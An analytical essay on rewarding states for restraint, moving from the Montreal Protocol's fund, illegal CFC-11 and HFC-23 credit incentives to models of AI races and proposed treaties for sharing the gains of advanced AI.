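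Cheap substitutes reduce V, the value of keeping the restricted technology in the acceptance inequality, so a modest grant is enough. The grant probably decided when the countries with the largest home markets joined and how quickly they converted. The same grant probably would not have worked if giving up CFCs had meant giving up refrigeration.

Some companies might have converted without help. Zawya's *United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) secures funding for 43 projects* describes Brazilian manufacturers that have converted entire product lines and paid for further conversions themselves. UNIDO, which issued this press release and is one of the agencies that carry out the fund's work, presents the conversions as proof that its projects stimulate private investment. But the new equipment may equally have been profitable for these companies already, in which case the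 fund paid for something they would soon have bought anyway.

### Why the grants did not spread the technology

A refrigerator factory that blows foam with a hydrocarbon does not need CFCs. Its workers learn to store flammable gas and detect leaks, which does not help anyone make CFCs. The fund also required factories to destroy the equipment they replaced, or make it unusable, so that they could not sell it or return to the old process. After a successful conversion, a country had the product it wanted and fewer machines that could use CFCs.

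India's CIRUS reactor had the opposite effect because the benefit itself, the reactor, produced the plutonium for a bomb. With CFCs, most of the overlap between the benefit and the restricted technology was in factories the recipients already had, which the fund was paying to convert or close. China and India also knew how to make the chemicals before they joined, so there was little left to teach them.

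Chemical production was a partial exception. Some plants that make HCFC-22, a common refrigerant that the treaty allowed for longer than CFCs, can switch to making CFCs with fairly small changes. A country that moved from CFCs to HCFCs could keep some ability to make CFCs again. This mattered less than an enrichment plant does, because a secret batch of CFCs slightly worsens a slow global problem and does not give a government a weapon that others must respond to immediately.

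### Illegal CFC-11 in eastern China

After the legal plants closed, people still knew how to make CFCs, and manufacturers still wanted a cheap way to blow foam. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the concentration of atmospheric CFC-11 was falling only about half as fast as it had before 2012. They calculated that annual global emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent, while countries were reporting almost no production. Old foam and refrigerators still leak CFC-11, but it was hard to see why these leaks would suddenly increase.

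In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the increase to eastern China. They used measurements from stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, which sometimes receive air from China. They combined peaks in the readings with wind models and estimated that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Most of this increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, and it accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise.

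Campaigners had meanwhile found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using CFC-11 because it cost less than the legal alternative. The extra emissions equaled about a seventh of China's annual CFC production in 1999, when it signed its closure agreement. Illegal production was probably larger than the emissions, because foam traps much of the gas for decades.

China had taken the fund's money to close its CFC plants and convert its foam industry. But the evidence suggests that private companies broke Chinese law, not that the government decided to abandon the treaty. After the findings appeared, the authorities inspected foam factories and shut down illegal plants. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen back to about 5,000 tonnes a year, close to their level before the increase. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019.

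The episode shows a weakness of paying a government for a permanent change in private behaviour. Once the fund has paid the last instalment for closing a CFC plant, that money cannot deter someone from opening an illegal one years later. China had other reasons to act, including its reputation and a separate agreement under which the fund was paying it up to $385 million to stop producing HCFCs.

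### Payments that rewarded HFC-23

HFC-23 is a by-product of making HCFC-22. A tonne of it warms the climate more than 10,000 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide. In the 2000s the Clean Development Mechanism, a carbon market under the Kyoto Protocol, gave factories in developing countries credits for destroying HFC-23. The factories sold these credits to buyers in industrial countries that had to meet emission limits.

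Suppose a factory made 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year and 3 per cent as much HFC-23, or 300 tonnes. Each tonne of HFC-23 counted on the market as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so destroying all of it earned about 3.5 million credits, worth €35 million at €10 each. The HCFC-22 might sell for less than half of that. In 2007 Michael Wara, a legal scholar, estimated in *Nature* that such projects could earn up to €4.7 billion by 2012 for destroying gas, at a cost of less than €100 million.

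A factory could therefore make more money from its waste than from its product. The market's rules excluded new factories and limited the claims of old ones, but owners within those limits still had a reason to keep making HCFC-22 and to avoid reducing the by-product, HFC-23. Lambert Schneider studied the plants' records and found that some plants generated less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for it. The European Union stopped accepting the credits in 2013.

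The carbon market paid for each tonne of HFC-23 destroyed, at a price unrelated to the cost of destroying it, and recipients could influence how many tonnes there were to destroy. The Multilateral Fund instead paid agreed costs, and only at factories that already existed on a fixed date. The Fund now also finances HFC-23 destruction under the Kigali Amendment, which requires countries to destroy this by-product as far as practicable.

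Measurements of HFC-23 nevertheless disagree with what countries report. Kieran Stanley and colleagues estimated in 2020 that global emissions had reached a record of about 15,900 tonnes in 2018, whereas reported destruction in China and India implied only about 2,400 tonnes. Either factories were destroying much less than they claimed, or there were substantial unreported sources. The discrepancy was among the more contentious issues at the 2025 meeting of the treaty's members, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

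It was still unresolved a year later in Kigali, where the members encouraged governments to share atmospheric data voluntarily and asked their scientists for more analysis. They also discussed building monitoring stations in regions that have few or none, particularly in the Global South. The stations that helped to locate the illegal CFC-11 happened to be downwind of eastern China, and a similar source elsewhere could go unnoticed for much longer. The members agreed that the gaps were important but could not settle matters such as operational arrangements with host countries, and they made no decision on the stations.

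## Why sharing technology can be more credible than paying

The Multilateral Fund could pay factories to destroy their CFC equipment because the factories had good substitutes and lost little. A state that gives up a more valuable technology also gives up leverage, since the provider may stop paying once the state can no longer resume work on it. Stafford and Trager found that sharing technology sometimes works where payment does not, because the recipient keeps up well enough to restart if the provider breaks its word.

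GovAI, the research centre behind the preliminary paper, lists it as a journal article on its *International institutions and agreements* page but names no journal, so outside reviewers may not have checked the numerical results.

### A race with a prize at the end

The model has two countries, a leader and a laggard, each with a stock of knowledge about AI. In every period, each country decides whether to pay for research. Research produces a discovery only some of the time, so a lucky laggard can overtake the leader. Research can also cause an accident that harms both countries. Enough discoveries lead to a breakthrough, which the paper calls transformative AI, but nobody knows how many it will take. The first country to reach it receives a benefit in every later period, and the other suffers a loss.

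Ordinary discoveries are valuable too. A country gets the whole benefit of a discovery while only it has it, and half once both countries do. In one of the paper's examples, a period of research costs 1 and a discovery is worth 0.9 per period, so when the leader shares it, the leader loses 0.45 per period and the laggard gains the same amount.

Under the sharing agreement, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between the two countries stays the same. If the leader withholds a discovery or the laggard resumes research, the agreement ends permanently and they go back to competing. The leader never shares the final breakthrough.

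Both countries can gain from this. The leader is certain to win, and the laggard receives a growing stock of technology without paying for research. Accidents also become half as common, because only the leader does research and the laggard uses only what the leader has already tested. In the same example, each country's expected loss from accidents falls from 0.5 to 0.25 per period.

### Why payments can unravel

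If the leader pays the laggard a lump sum to stop, the laggard can take the money and continue the race. Yearly payments avoid this problem, but the leader pulls further ahead while the laggard stands still, until the leader no longer has a reason to pay.

In a simplified example that is not from the paper, the prize is worth 100, and the laggard would have a 30 per cent chance of winning it if it raced now. The leader offers the laggard 10 a year for as long as it stays out of the race. Each year without research reduces the laggard's chance of winning.

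| Year | Laggard's chance if it races | Leader's expected loss from a race | Leader's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30 | Pays 10 |
| 2 | 20% | 20 | Pays 10 |
| 3 | 10% | 10 | Pays 10, but only just |
| 4 | 5% | 5 | Stops |

In the fourth year the leader would be paying 10 to avoid an expected loss of 5, so it would stop. The laggard can work this out before it signs. It would collect 30 over three years, and if restarting a closed programme costs 5, its remaining chance would then be worth 5 − 5 = 0. Leaving the deal earlier is no better, since after one payment it would have 10 + 20 − 5 = 25. Racing immediately is worth 30. The deal is therefore at best as good as racing, and any impatience or doubt about the leader would make the laggard refuse.

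A larger payment would not make the deal hold. At 15 a year, the leader would stop paying in the third year. The laggard's chance of winning would still be worth more than the cost of restarting, so the race would go ahead.

Now suppose the leader shares discoveries instead, which loses it 10 a year and keeps the laggard's chance at 30 per cent. In the fourth year, withholding technology would save the leader 10 but start a race with an expected loss of 30, so it keeps its word. By then the laggard has had three years of technology and still has nearly all its original bargaining power.

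This example covers one year at a time. A leader that expected to share for many years would add up the costs, and the total could exceed 30. The full model includes all future periods and the accidents the leader avoids when the laggard does no research.

In the full model, Stafford and Trager find that a deal based on payments fails when discoveries are frequent but the breakthrough is probably a long way off. The laggard would restart shortly before the leader was due to stop paying. The leader expects this and would stop sooner, so the laggard would restart sooner still, and the deal fails at the outset. If discoveries are rare, the gap between them grows so slowly that even a laggard close to losing its payments can expect them to continue for a long time.

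Sharing can succeed in cases where payment cannot. But in some versions of the model both kinds of deal hold, and in others only payments do.

### How far behind the laggard can be

When the prize is large, a sharing agreement may need a laggard that is far enough behind to concede the race but close enough to worry the leader. In one of the paper's examples, the winner gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4. A laggard one discovery behind prefers to race, and a leader three or more ahead prefers to keep its discoveries to itself, so sharing works for both only when the gap is two.

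If losing costs 1 instead of 4, no gap between the two countries allows an agreement. The laggard would now concede the prize however far behind it was, but the leader has so little to lose from a race that it will not share. Higher stakes can therefore make an agreement easier to reach. They make the laggard harder to satisfy, but they also make the leader willing to share with rivals that are further behind.

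The outcome also depends on the value of ordinary discoveries. If they are worth little, a country far behind drops out without any reward, and if they are worth a great deal, both countries race whatever the gap. The agreement that needs a middling gap appears between these extremes, when discoveries come often and each is unlikely to be the breakthrough.

A leader has little reason to keep a promise to share technology with countries so far behind that it does not fear losing to them. In advanced AI, that includes most of the world. The model allows one exception, when a distant country is determined to do research anyway and its accidents could be harmful enough that the leader would rather share technology than suffer them. That country's bargaining power then comes from the damage it might do by mistake. But the model includes only two countries, so it cannot show how a leader would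 treat one close rival and a hundred distant states at the same time.

### When one side cannot check the other

In the basic model, each country sees everything the other does. Stafford and Trager relax this in two extensions.

In one extension, the laggard can do research in secret while it continues to receive technology. It cannot openly use what it discovers, and an accident would expose the research. For some parameter values, the laggard gains by cheating, so the leader expects it to cheat and refuses to share. For others, the laggard is better off complying even though nobody can inspect it. This is more likely when the breakthrough is many periods away or when accidents are frequent or very harmful, because the laggard then risks a lot for a small chance of winning.

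In the other extension, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so it cannot insist on receiving an older one each time the leader makes a new one. The leader instead hands over one discovery at fixed intervals. This can work too, but bad luck can end it. Suppose the leader is two discoveries ahead, has a 25 per cent chance of a new one in each period, and must share one every four periods. If it makes no discoveries in the first twelve periods, which has a probability of 0.75¹² ≈ 3 per cent, the first two transfers use up its lead and it has nothing to hand over at the third. The laggard cannot tell whether the leader was unlucky or dishonest, so the agreement collapses even though the leader did not cheat.

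These tests are demanding because one country has no monitoring at all. But each extension leaves only one side uninformed, whereas two real governments would probably both have something to hide.

Better information can also make a race more dangerous. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) modelled states competing to deploy a risky military technology. States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and sacrifice safety to win. On balance, open information was safer than private information, except in races where a small lead greatly improved the odds of victory. A technology-sharing agreement would reveal some information about the leader's capabilities, because what it shares is a clue to how advanced it is.

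### The cost of a believable promise

The recipient's latent capability makes the provider's promise believable. If the recipient closes its laboratories, C, the cost of its programme in the acceptance inequality, rises and the provider can safely stop paying. Sharing technology prevents that rise. The provider still has something to lose, so the recipient can trust its promise more, and p rises. But this works by preserving the ability that the provider wanted the recipient to give up.

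Suppose the leader has 12 discoveries and the laggard 10 when they sign, and the leader then makes 20 more. The leader would have 32 under either agreement, while the laggard would have 30 if the leader shared its technology and 10 if it paid instead. If a new government then abandoned the deal, a laggard that had received money would be 22 discoveries behind and might not bother to race, whereas one that had received technology would be two behind and would start from a far more advanced position. Stafford and Trager accept that a payment agreement would better withstand unexpected events that might tempt the laggard back into the race.

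The model probably understates the downside of sharing technology. It assumes that shared knowledge is safe because the leader has already used it without trouble, and that the laggard's capability matters only if it affects who finishes first. But a state that loses the race could still misuse the technology or have it stolen.

A careful provider would try to share just enough to keep C steady. If it shares too little, the recipient's threat to restart weakens. If it shares so much that C falls, the recipient can demand more for the same restraint. This would be difficult because knowledge can't be counted in units. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could share all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule. Either rule would be easier to check than a promise to preserve a gap, but neither guarantees a constant gap.

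The model ends at the breakthrough, so the paper does not examine whether the winner would then share the prize. The same reasoning suggests that it might not, because the laggard could no longer threaten to win. A promise to share the gains from a finished technology would need some other support, such as the leader's concern for its reputation or its need for the recipient's cooperation on something else.

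### When sharing brings a laggard into the race

Sharing could also persuade a country to compete when it would otherwise have stayed out. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), another preliminary paper, studies when states deploy a dangerous technology before they know how to use it safely. Each state gains knowledge over time and chooses whether to wait, deploy a cautious version or deploy the most powerful version it can. A more powerful version is more likely to win but more likely to cause a disaster that both states regard as worse than losing. The paper measures enmity by how much a state minds the other's victory.

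Whether catching up raises or lowers the shared risk depends on where the laggard starts. A weak laggard waits because even a reckless attempt would probably fail, so the danger rises if it gets closer. A fairly capable laggard that badly fears losing is already willing to make a reckless attempt. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, catching up lowers the shared risk in that case, because the laggard can then compete with a version of the technology it understands better.

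In the model, whether the laggard acts depends roughly on enmity multiplied by the chance that the less advanced version will end the race. With enmity of 0.4 and a 20 per cent chance, the product is 0.08. If shared technology raises the chance to 60 per cent, the product triples to 0.24, which may be enough to make the laggard act. Reducing enmity to a third of its original level would cancel the increase.

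States in this model cannot share technology with each other, so the conclusion about sharing is an inference, though one that Stafford and colleagues also draw. They warn that greater openness could turn incapable laggards into capable ones and raise the risk dramatically. This complicates the earlier result, because the sharing agreement needs a laggard that could race, and such a laggard may be the most dangerous kind if the agreement breaks down while it is still behind.

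Even sharing safety research can backfire. In a numerical example with fairly low enmity, the laggard holds off deploying its most powerful version if that version has more than about a 17 per cent chance of causing a disaster at each attempt. Above about 20 per cent, the leader holds off too. Below 17 per cent, both deploy the most powerful version they have. A safety improvement that cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent could make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would start taking a risk they had previously avoided. Larger improvements reduce the danger, as do improvements to technology that states would deploy anyway.

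These models describe countries competing for the same prize, which fits the nuclear bargains poorly. Stafford and Trager use the Non-Proliferation Treaty as their case, but its five nuclear-weapon states already had the bomb. Stafford and colleagues mention a 2016 model by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe in which one state tries to master a technology and another, which is not racing, tries to stop it. That is closer to the position of the United States and North Korea in 1994, when North Korea could threaten to get the bomb but not to get it first. A provider in this position keeps its promise because it fears a new nuclear state, and it may be able to attack instead of providing benefits.

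### How quickly a recipient could catch up

A provider needs time to respond if the recipient cheats. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), a working paper on pausing frontier AI development, estimates how much time there might be. In its model, a leader and a follower six months behind both agree to pause. In the main scenario, a follower that secretly resumed would need 12 months to reach the leader's level. Most of its early progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and these run out as the gap closes.

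A follower with the same computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months, relying on its own research alone. Gan assumes that research capacity doubles every 12 months, so six months earlier the leader had 2^(−0.5) ≈ 0.71 of its present capacity. The time to catch up is then

12 × log₂(1 + 1 − 0.71) ≈ 4.4 months

The follower covers the leader's last six months of progress in less time because it has today's larger capacity to work with.

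Less time to respond means inspectors have to work faster. In Gan's example, a country's payoff is 2.5 from cooperating, 3.2 from a secret advance that succeeds, and 1.0 if the other side catches it in time and the race resumes. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of getting caught reaches about 32 per cent, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5. Inspectors must reach that detection rate before the follower catches up, and doing so in 4.4 months instead of 12 takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the cost Gan assumes, that is more than either country would pay, and the agreement fails. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could at least begin.

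All these figures are illustrative. Gan took the 12-month target from an earlier scenario and built it into the model, and the payoffs are assumed rather than estimated. The model also leaves out rewards, since neither country gives the other anything except its own restraint. It does not count the security risk of opening secret facilities to inspectors, and it examines one decision at a time instead of years of renewals and disputes.

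Even so, the comparison shows a problem with sharing computing power or technical knowledge. Stafford and Trager's leader keeps its promise because the laggard could catch up, so the laggard must not fall too far behind. Gan's leader can trust the follower only if catching up takes long enough for inspectors to detect the attempt and for the leader to react. Any transfer that speeds up the recipient therefore makes the provider's promise more believable and the recipient's less so. The time for detection and reaction shrinks even without a transfer, because computing power continues to grow during the pause. In the main scenario, that time falls from 12 months to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two.

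Safety research may be an exception. Gan considers an agreement that requires both countries to do the same amount of it, verified by inspectors. Cooperation becomes more valuable because a catastrophe is less likely, but the follower cannot catch up any faster. The agreement remains worth keeping until about month 25 instead of month 19. This result assumes that safety knowledge does not also make systems more powerful, which is not always true in practice. It also assumes that countries do not take greater risks once the technology seems safer, as they sometimes do in the model by Stafford and colleagues.

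## Proposals to share the gains of advanced AI with states that hold back

In Stafford and Trager's model, the trailing country gives up its research and receives the leader's older discoveries. Other researchers have drafted plans for real governments, which differ most in how much restraint they require. Some would let a country build any AI system it liked if it followed common safety rules. Others would require it to leave the most advanced systems to someone else, or would ban those systems everywhere. Safety rules are a small burden on a country with no frontier developers. A promise never to have any could shape its economy for decades, so the country should get much more in return.

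Three plans are detailed enough to compare term by term. O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* offers benefits in exchange for safety rules. *An international project to develop AGI*, a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, contains a draft treaty for a joint project called Intelsat for AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to stop every country, including the United States and China, from building AI much smarter than humans at all mental tasks. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that favours a halt.

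| | Chips for Peace | Intelsat for AGI | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The states that gain most from AI | The joint project, out of its profits | The United States and China fund the administration, with no payments to other states |
| Who receives | Members, especially in the Global South | Every state in good standing | Every state that joins |
| What recipients give up | Unregulated frontier development | Very large training runs without the project's permission | Much smaller training runs, and some AI research |
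| How others check | Inspections, peer review and monitoring of large computing providers | Oversight of large training runs, with no inspectorate named | Chip registers, inspectors in data centres and national intelligence |
| Cost of a breach | Expulsion and loss of advanced AI hardware and software | Loss of the profit share and of all AI-related trade | Sanctions, loss of chips and, as a last resort, sabotage or military attack |

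### Benefits in return for safety rules

Members of Chips for Peace could continue developing frontier AI. They would hold their companies to a common safety standard and help keep dangerous systems away from non-members. The scheme would leave systems without dangerous capabilities to ordinary national law.

O'Keefe wants the recipients "in the driver's seat" when members decide what to share, rather than fixing the benefit in advance. He expects different countries to choose different things, which might include subsidised access to AI models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for a country's own use, workforce training, or cash. This flexibility is sensible, but it leaves a government guessing at B, the value of the benefit, much as Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty does. O'Keefe also expects competition from China, which may offer technology with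 fewer conditions.

One reason to offer benefits in exchange for safety rules in a country without an advanced AI industry is that carelessness there can endanger other countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares AI misuse in the Global South to failures of biosafety there, which also threaten rich countries. It proposes four institutions, including a US-led partnership in which allied countries would train a frontier model under tight security. Users in participating countries would access the model online, either directly from the partnership or through a licensed local company. For other countries, the paper points to agreements under the Convention on Biological Diversity, including the Nagoya Protocol, which it describes as an exchange of benefits for genetic resources or biosafety.

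The biological bargain is the stronger of the two. A country with rare plants controls something foreign companies want, and can refuse access to the next company if the last one did not pay. Most developing countries have no such hold over AI companies. They can offer to prevent misuse, but the provider cannot easily tell how much misuse they have prevented, or whether there would have been any.

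*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem, that billions of people may miss out on AI altogether. The framework, from a governance research group at Oxford, combines redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity-building, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. It defines benefit-sharing as fair access to AI's gains "under conditions of safety". On this view, fairness gives a country a claim to these gains even if it has no AI programme to give up, while safety limits what providers share. By Baldwin's definition, though, a benefit the recipient was already entitled to expect is hardly a reward, and withholding it would feel like a punishment.

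Technology transfer can also work against non-proliferation. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends controlled flows of computing power, algorithms, data and applications, so that developing countries can "leapfrog" in technological capacity. Mostafa Tolba used the same word in London in 1990, when he wanted developing countries to skip CFCs and go straight to the substitutes. A country that leapfrogs in AI would instead reach the technology that worries the provider sooner. The paper's precedent is the technology-transfer provisions of the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. These oblige rich members to give their companies incentives to transfer technology to the least developed countries, but they set no amount.

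### Benefits in return for abstention

An early proposal was *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis. The consortium would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. It could begin with narrow systems for particular scientific problems, such as curing cancer, and release the results after checking that they were safe. Members would not necessarily see the consortium's internal research.

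A cancer drug meets a real need without revealing how to train a frontier model, so it is an almost perfect substitute for the technology a country gives up. But countries would have to stop their own AI work at once, while the cures would arrive later, if at all, and the consortium would decide which diseases to study.

Forethought's draft is more specific about money. It takes its name from Intelsat, the satellite consortium that the United States and its partners founded in 1964. Votes in Intelsat depended on investment, and the United States began with a majority. The AI version would have nine founding members. Five are the English-speaking allies that share intelligence (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are included because nobody can make advanced chips without them.

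The United States would hold 52 per cent of the project's equity and the other founders 15 per cent. Other governments, including China's, and very large companies could buy 23 per cent. The last 10 per cent would belong to all states in good standing, whether or not they had joined.

To stay in good standing, a non-member must not have attacked member states, for example through their computer networks. It must also be able to show that it has not tried to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP without the project's permission. FLOP are floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs during training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, Nvidia chips many developers use for training, would need about two years to perform 10²⁴. Reaching 10²⁷ would take a thousand times as much computation, or about 64,000 H100s running for six months. At the 2025 price of roughly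 $500,000 for 16, the chips alone would cost about $2 billion.

Non-members in good standing could also buy access to the models the project chose to release, and trade in products developed with AI. The project would promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty, and to give others a fair share of resources that AI made newly valuable. But only members could buy frontier chips, so non-members would lose access to the best hardware as well as accepting a limit on training.

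The founding members would get better protection against default than anyone else. Each would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and the leaders of all nine countries could use kill switches in the project's data centres. If the United States tried to take over the project, Japan or the Netherlands could shut it down, although the United States might reject this arrangement, according to the note. Non-members would have no kill switch, and the project would decide their standing by a two-thirds vote. Together, the founders would hold 67 per cent of the equity, just enough to declare a state in breach without any other shareholder's support.

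### Who would get the ten per cent

Half of the 10 per cent would go to countries in equal shares, and half in proportion to population. If the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year and paid all of it out, and 180 states with a combined 7 billion people were in good standing, the pool would be $100 billion. Each state would get about $278 million ($50 billion ÷ 180), plus about $7.14 per inhabitant ($50 billion ÷ 7 billion).

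| Population | Equal share | Population share | Total | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $278 million | $7 million | $285 million | $285 |
| 50 million | $278 million | $357 million | $635 million | $13 |
| 1.4 billion | $278 million | $10 billion | $10.3 billion | $7 |

The formula is extremely generous to very small countries. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would receive about $28,000 per person every year, several times its national output. But Tuvalu was not going to train a frontier model anyway. If only ten of the 180 states could realistically pass the threshold, the other 170 would still collect $47 billion from the half that is split equally. Baldwin had pointed out this drawback of relying on rewards.

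The states whose restraint matters most would find the offer much less attractive. China would get about $10 billion a year, roughly 0.05 per cent of its national output. If it won just 2 per cent of a market that yields $1 trillion in profit, it would earn twice that, or $20 billion. The United Arab Emirates, which has about 10 million people and ambitions in AI, would get about $350 million a year. It agreed to pay nearly 60 times that amount for the nuclear reactors at Barakah.

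Larger profits would not necessarily solve this. An AI system that could do nearly all economic work might earn far more than $1 trillion, and every payment would rise in proportion. But V, the value of a country's own programme, would also rise, because the same technology would be worth more to whoever had it.

The equal shares have some merit. A company that cannot train a large model at home might move to a small country with cheap electricity and no rules, so that country's cooperation has some value. Small states also make up much of the United Nations, and their support would make the project look less like an American monopoly. These are good reasons to pay small states something, but hardly several times their national output.

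Paying states according to their AI capability would direct more money to those that could build advanced AI, but it would also reward them for building more data centres before the payments began. The Multilateral Fund avoided a similar problem by refusing to pay for converting factories built after July 1995. An AI project could likewise base payments on each country's computing capacity on a fixed date, although governments might then exaggerate it.

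For a large rival, the money is probably the least important part of the offer. China could buy a stake and vote. With 10 per cent of the equity, it would earn another $100 billion a year on the same assumptions, before subtracting its investment. It would also care about the promise not to use AI against its sovereignty. That promise would have to hold after the project succeeded, when the founders would have little to fear from breaking it.

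Intelsat is a mixed precedent. Most countries eventually joined, but the Soviet Union stayed out and in 1971 set up a rival network, Intersputnik. Intersputnik did no great harm, but a second AGI project would defeat the purpose of the treaty, since a monopoly is supposed to give the developer time to slow down when the technology becomes dangerous.

The note's author has since become more doubtful about the case for any international AGI project. The author now thinks it more likely that AI systems that improve their own software will speed up progress only modestly, and that companies will learn to make AI behave as intended for ordinary commercial reasons. If both are true, a monopoly is less necessary, and so are payments to the countries it excludes. Forethought published the note as unfinished work from a line of research that the author does not plan to continue, with a warning that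 the specifics are almost certainly wrong.

### Asking for less

A provider can also reduce the benefits it has to share by asking for less restraint. Forethought's companion note, *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, proposes that the international project control only large training runs aimed at certain capabilities. The main one is automating AI research, which might let progress accelerate beyond anyone's control. Another is designing catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Other countries could still train large models for medicine, forecasting or education.

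V in the acceptance inequality then covers only the prohibited systems, so a smaller benefit is enough. Outsiders would also grow richer from the AI they were allowed to build, and would have more to lose by breaking the agreement.

The two kinds of system are hard to tell apart. A model that writes excellent software for hospitals can probably write software for AI research too, and someone could retrain a permitted model to do prohibited work. Forethought acknowledges these risks but replies that only a handful of companies could afford such large training runs, so supervisors could watch them closely. It adds that governments punish financial fraud without a precise definition of it. The fraud comparison works well for companies, which answer to courts, but less well for governments, which would have to accept other governments' judgement of what their models were for.

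### The MIRI draft's offer to third countries

Scher and colleagues set their limit a thousand times lower than Forethought's. Their draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than developers used for some well-known models of 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Sixteen H100s could reach the lower figure in about a week, so the rules would apply to university laboratories as well as large companies. Any group of chips larger than 16 H100s would have to be in a registered data centre, open to inspection. The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train.

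The United States and China could not sustain a halt without other countries. The proposal estimates that if only those two stopped, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. It expects most governments to join because they come to fear superintelligence. It suggests offering reluctant governments benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, then imposing sanctions if the benefits don't persuade them.

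Under the draft treaty, members would benefit mainly by being allowed to own and run AI chips under supervision. They could normally sell chips to one another, but not to non-members. Sales of chipmaking machines, even to members, would need the agreement of both Washington and Beijing, because a country could build up a chip industry as a member and then leave. The authors call the right to keep using chips a "positive incentive" to join.

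The agreement's offer of access to AI chips is closer to a threat by Baldwin's definition. Most countries can already buy the chips, subject to export controls. A country that joined the agreement could keep buying them under more supervision, while a country that refused would lose access. For a government that cannot afford a data centre, gaining or losing permission to own one matters little. An earlier stage of the plan includes pooled resources that would let countries benefit from AI without a full programme of their own, but the source of funding is not specified.

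By the paper's reasoning, the main benefit is survival. The paper argues that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify a halt. A country that accepts that figure has a strong reason to want the agreement but not necessarily to join it, because it would be just as safe outside if everyone else stopped. China and India could likewise wait for others to protect the ozone layer. The limits on chip sales give non-members something to lose, as the Montreal Protocol's trade limits did.

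The draft comes closer to proposing payment for restraint when it discusses individual scientists. It cites the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons researchers in peaceful work, as evidence that incentives can complement penalties. Employing a few thousand AI researchers would cost far less than compensating a government, but paying them would not compensate their country for giving up the programme.

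Leaving would be much harder than leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A member would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, surrender or disable its larger groups of AI chips and its advanced chip-making machines. This would close the loophole that lets a state acquire technology as a member and keep it after withdrawing. It would also make joining riskier for a government that doubts the promises of the United States or China, because it could not take this hardware with it if either country misused its position.

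### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, published its own recommendation, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as an arms control deal in which the United States and China jointly regulate frontier development, so that neither has to worry about the other racing ahead. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan recommends an agreement among all major powers, with companies in several countries "scaling slowly and safely". Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, wants AI companies to be open about "everything but the model weights".

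80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists broad diffusion of AI among the plan's main elements, alongside verification and transparency. Third countries would apparently gain from this diffusion, rather than from a fee for staying out. The piece also reports that the world economy might double every year even under the slowdown, so a modest share could be worth a great deal.

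Publishing the research would keep other countries close enough to the leaders to object if the leaders broke their promises, which is roughly how sharing works in Stafford and Trager's model. It would also help anyone who wanted to cheat, because a government that already knows the methods needs only the chips. The plan therefore depends heavily on other countries being able to find large data centres.

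### Objections from the recipients' side

Developing countries have received similar offers before. O'Keefe concedes that some in the Global South think earlier programmes, such as the IAEA's, fell short of their aspirations. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) make the same complaint about benefit-sharing in general and urge these countries to coordinate their claims before others set the terms.

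One fear is that the agreement would make today's ranking of states permanent. Forethought's note acknowledges that its plan would let the United States "entrench its dominance" in AI. On the assumptions used above, the American stake would earn $520 billion a year, or about $1,500 per American, compared with $7 per person in a country of 1.4 billion. The note accepts that the plan under-represents most of the world's people, but argues that the United States would not agree to less and that other countries would have even less influence if the United States built AGI alone.

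This is a reasonable defence if an American monopoly really is the alternative. If several countries could still compete, they would give up more under the draft treaty than they would lose without it. The treaty is also interim, and the parties would replace it within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. By then, outsiders would be negotiating with the owners of a finished technology. The non-nuclear states could at least have let the Non-Proliferation Treaty expire in 1995, although they did not.

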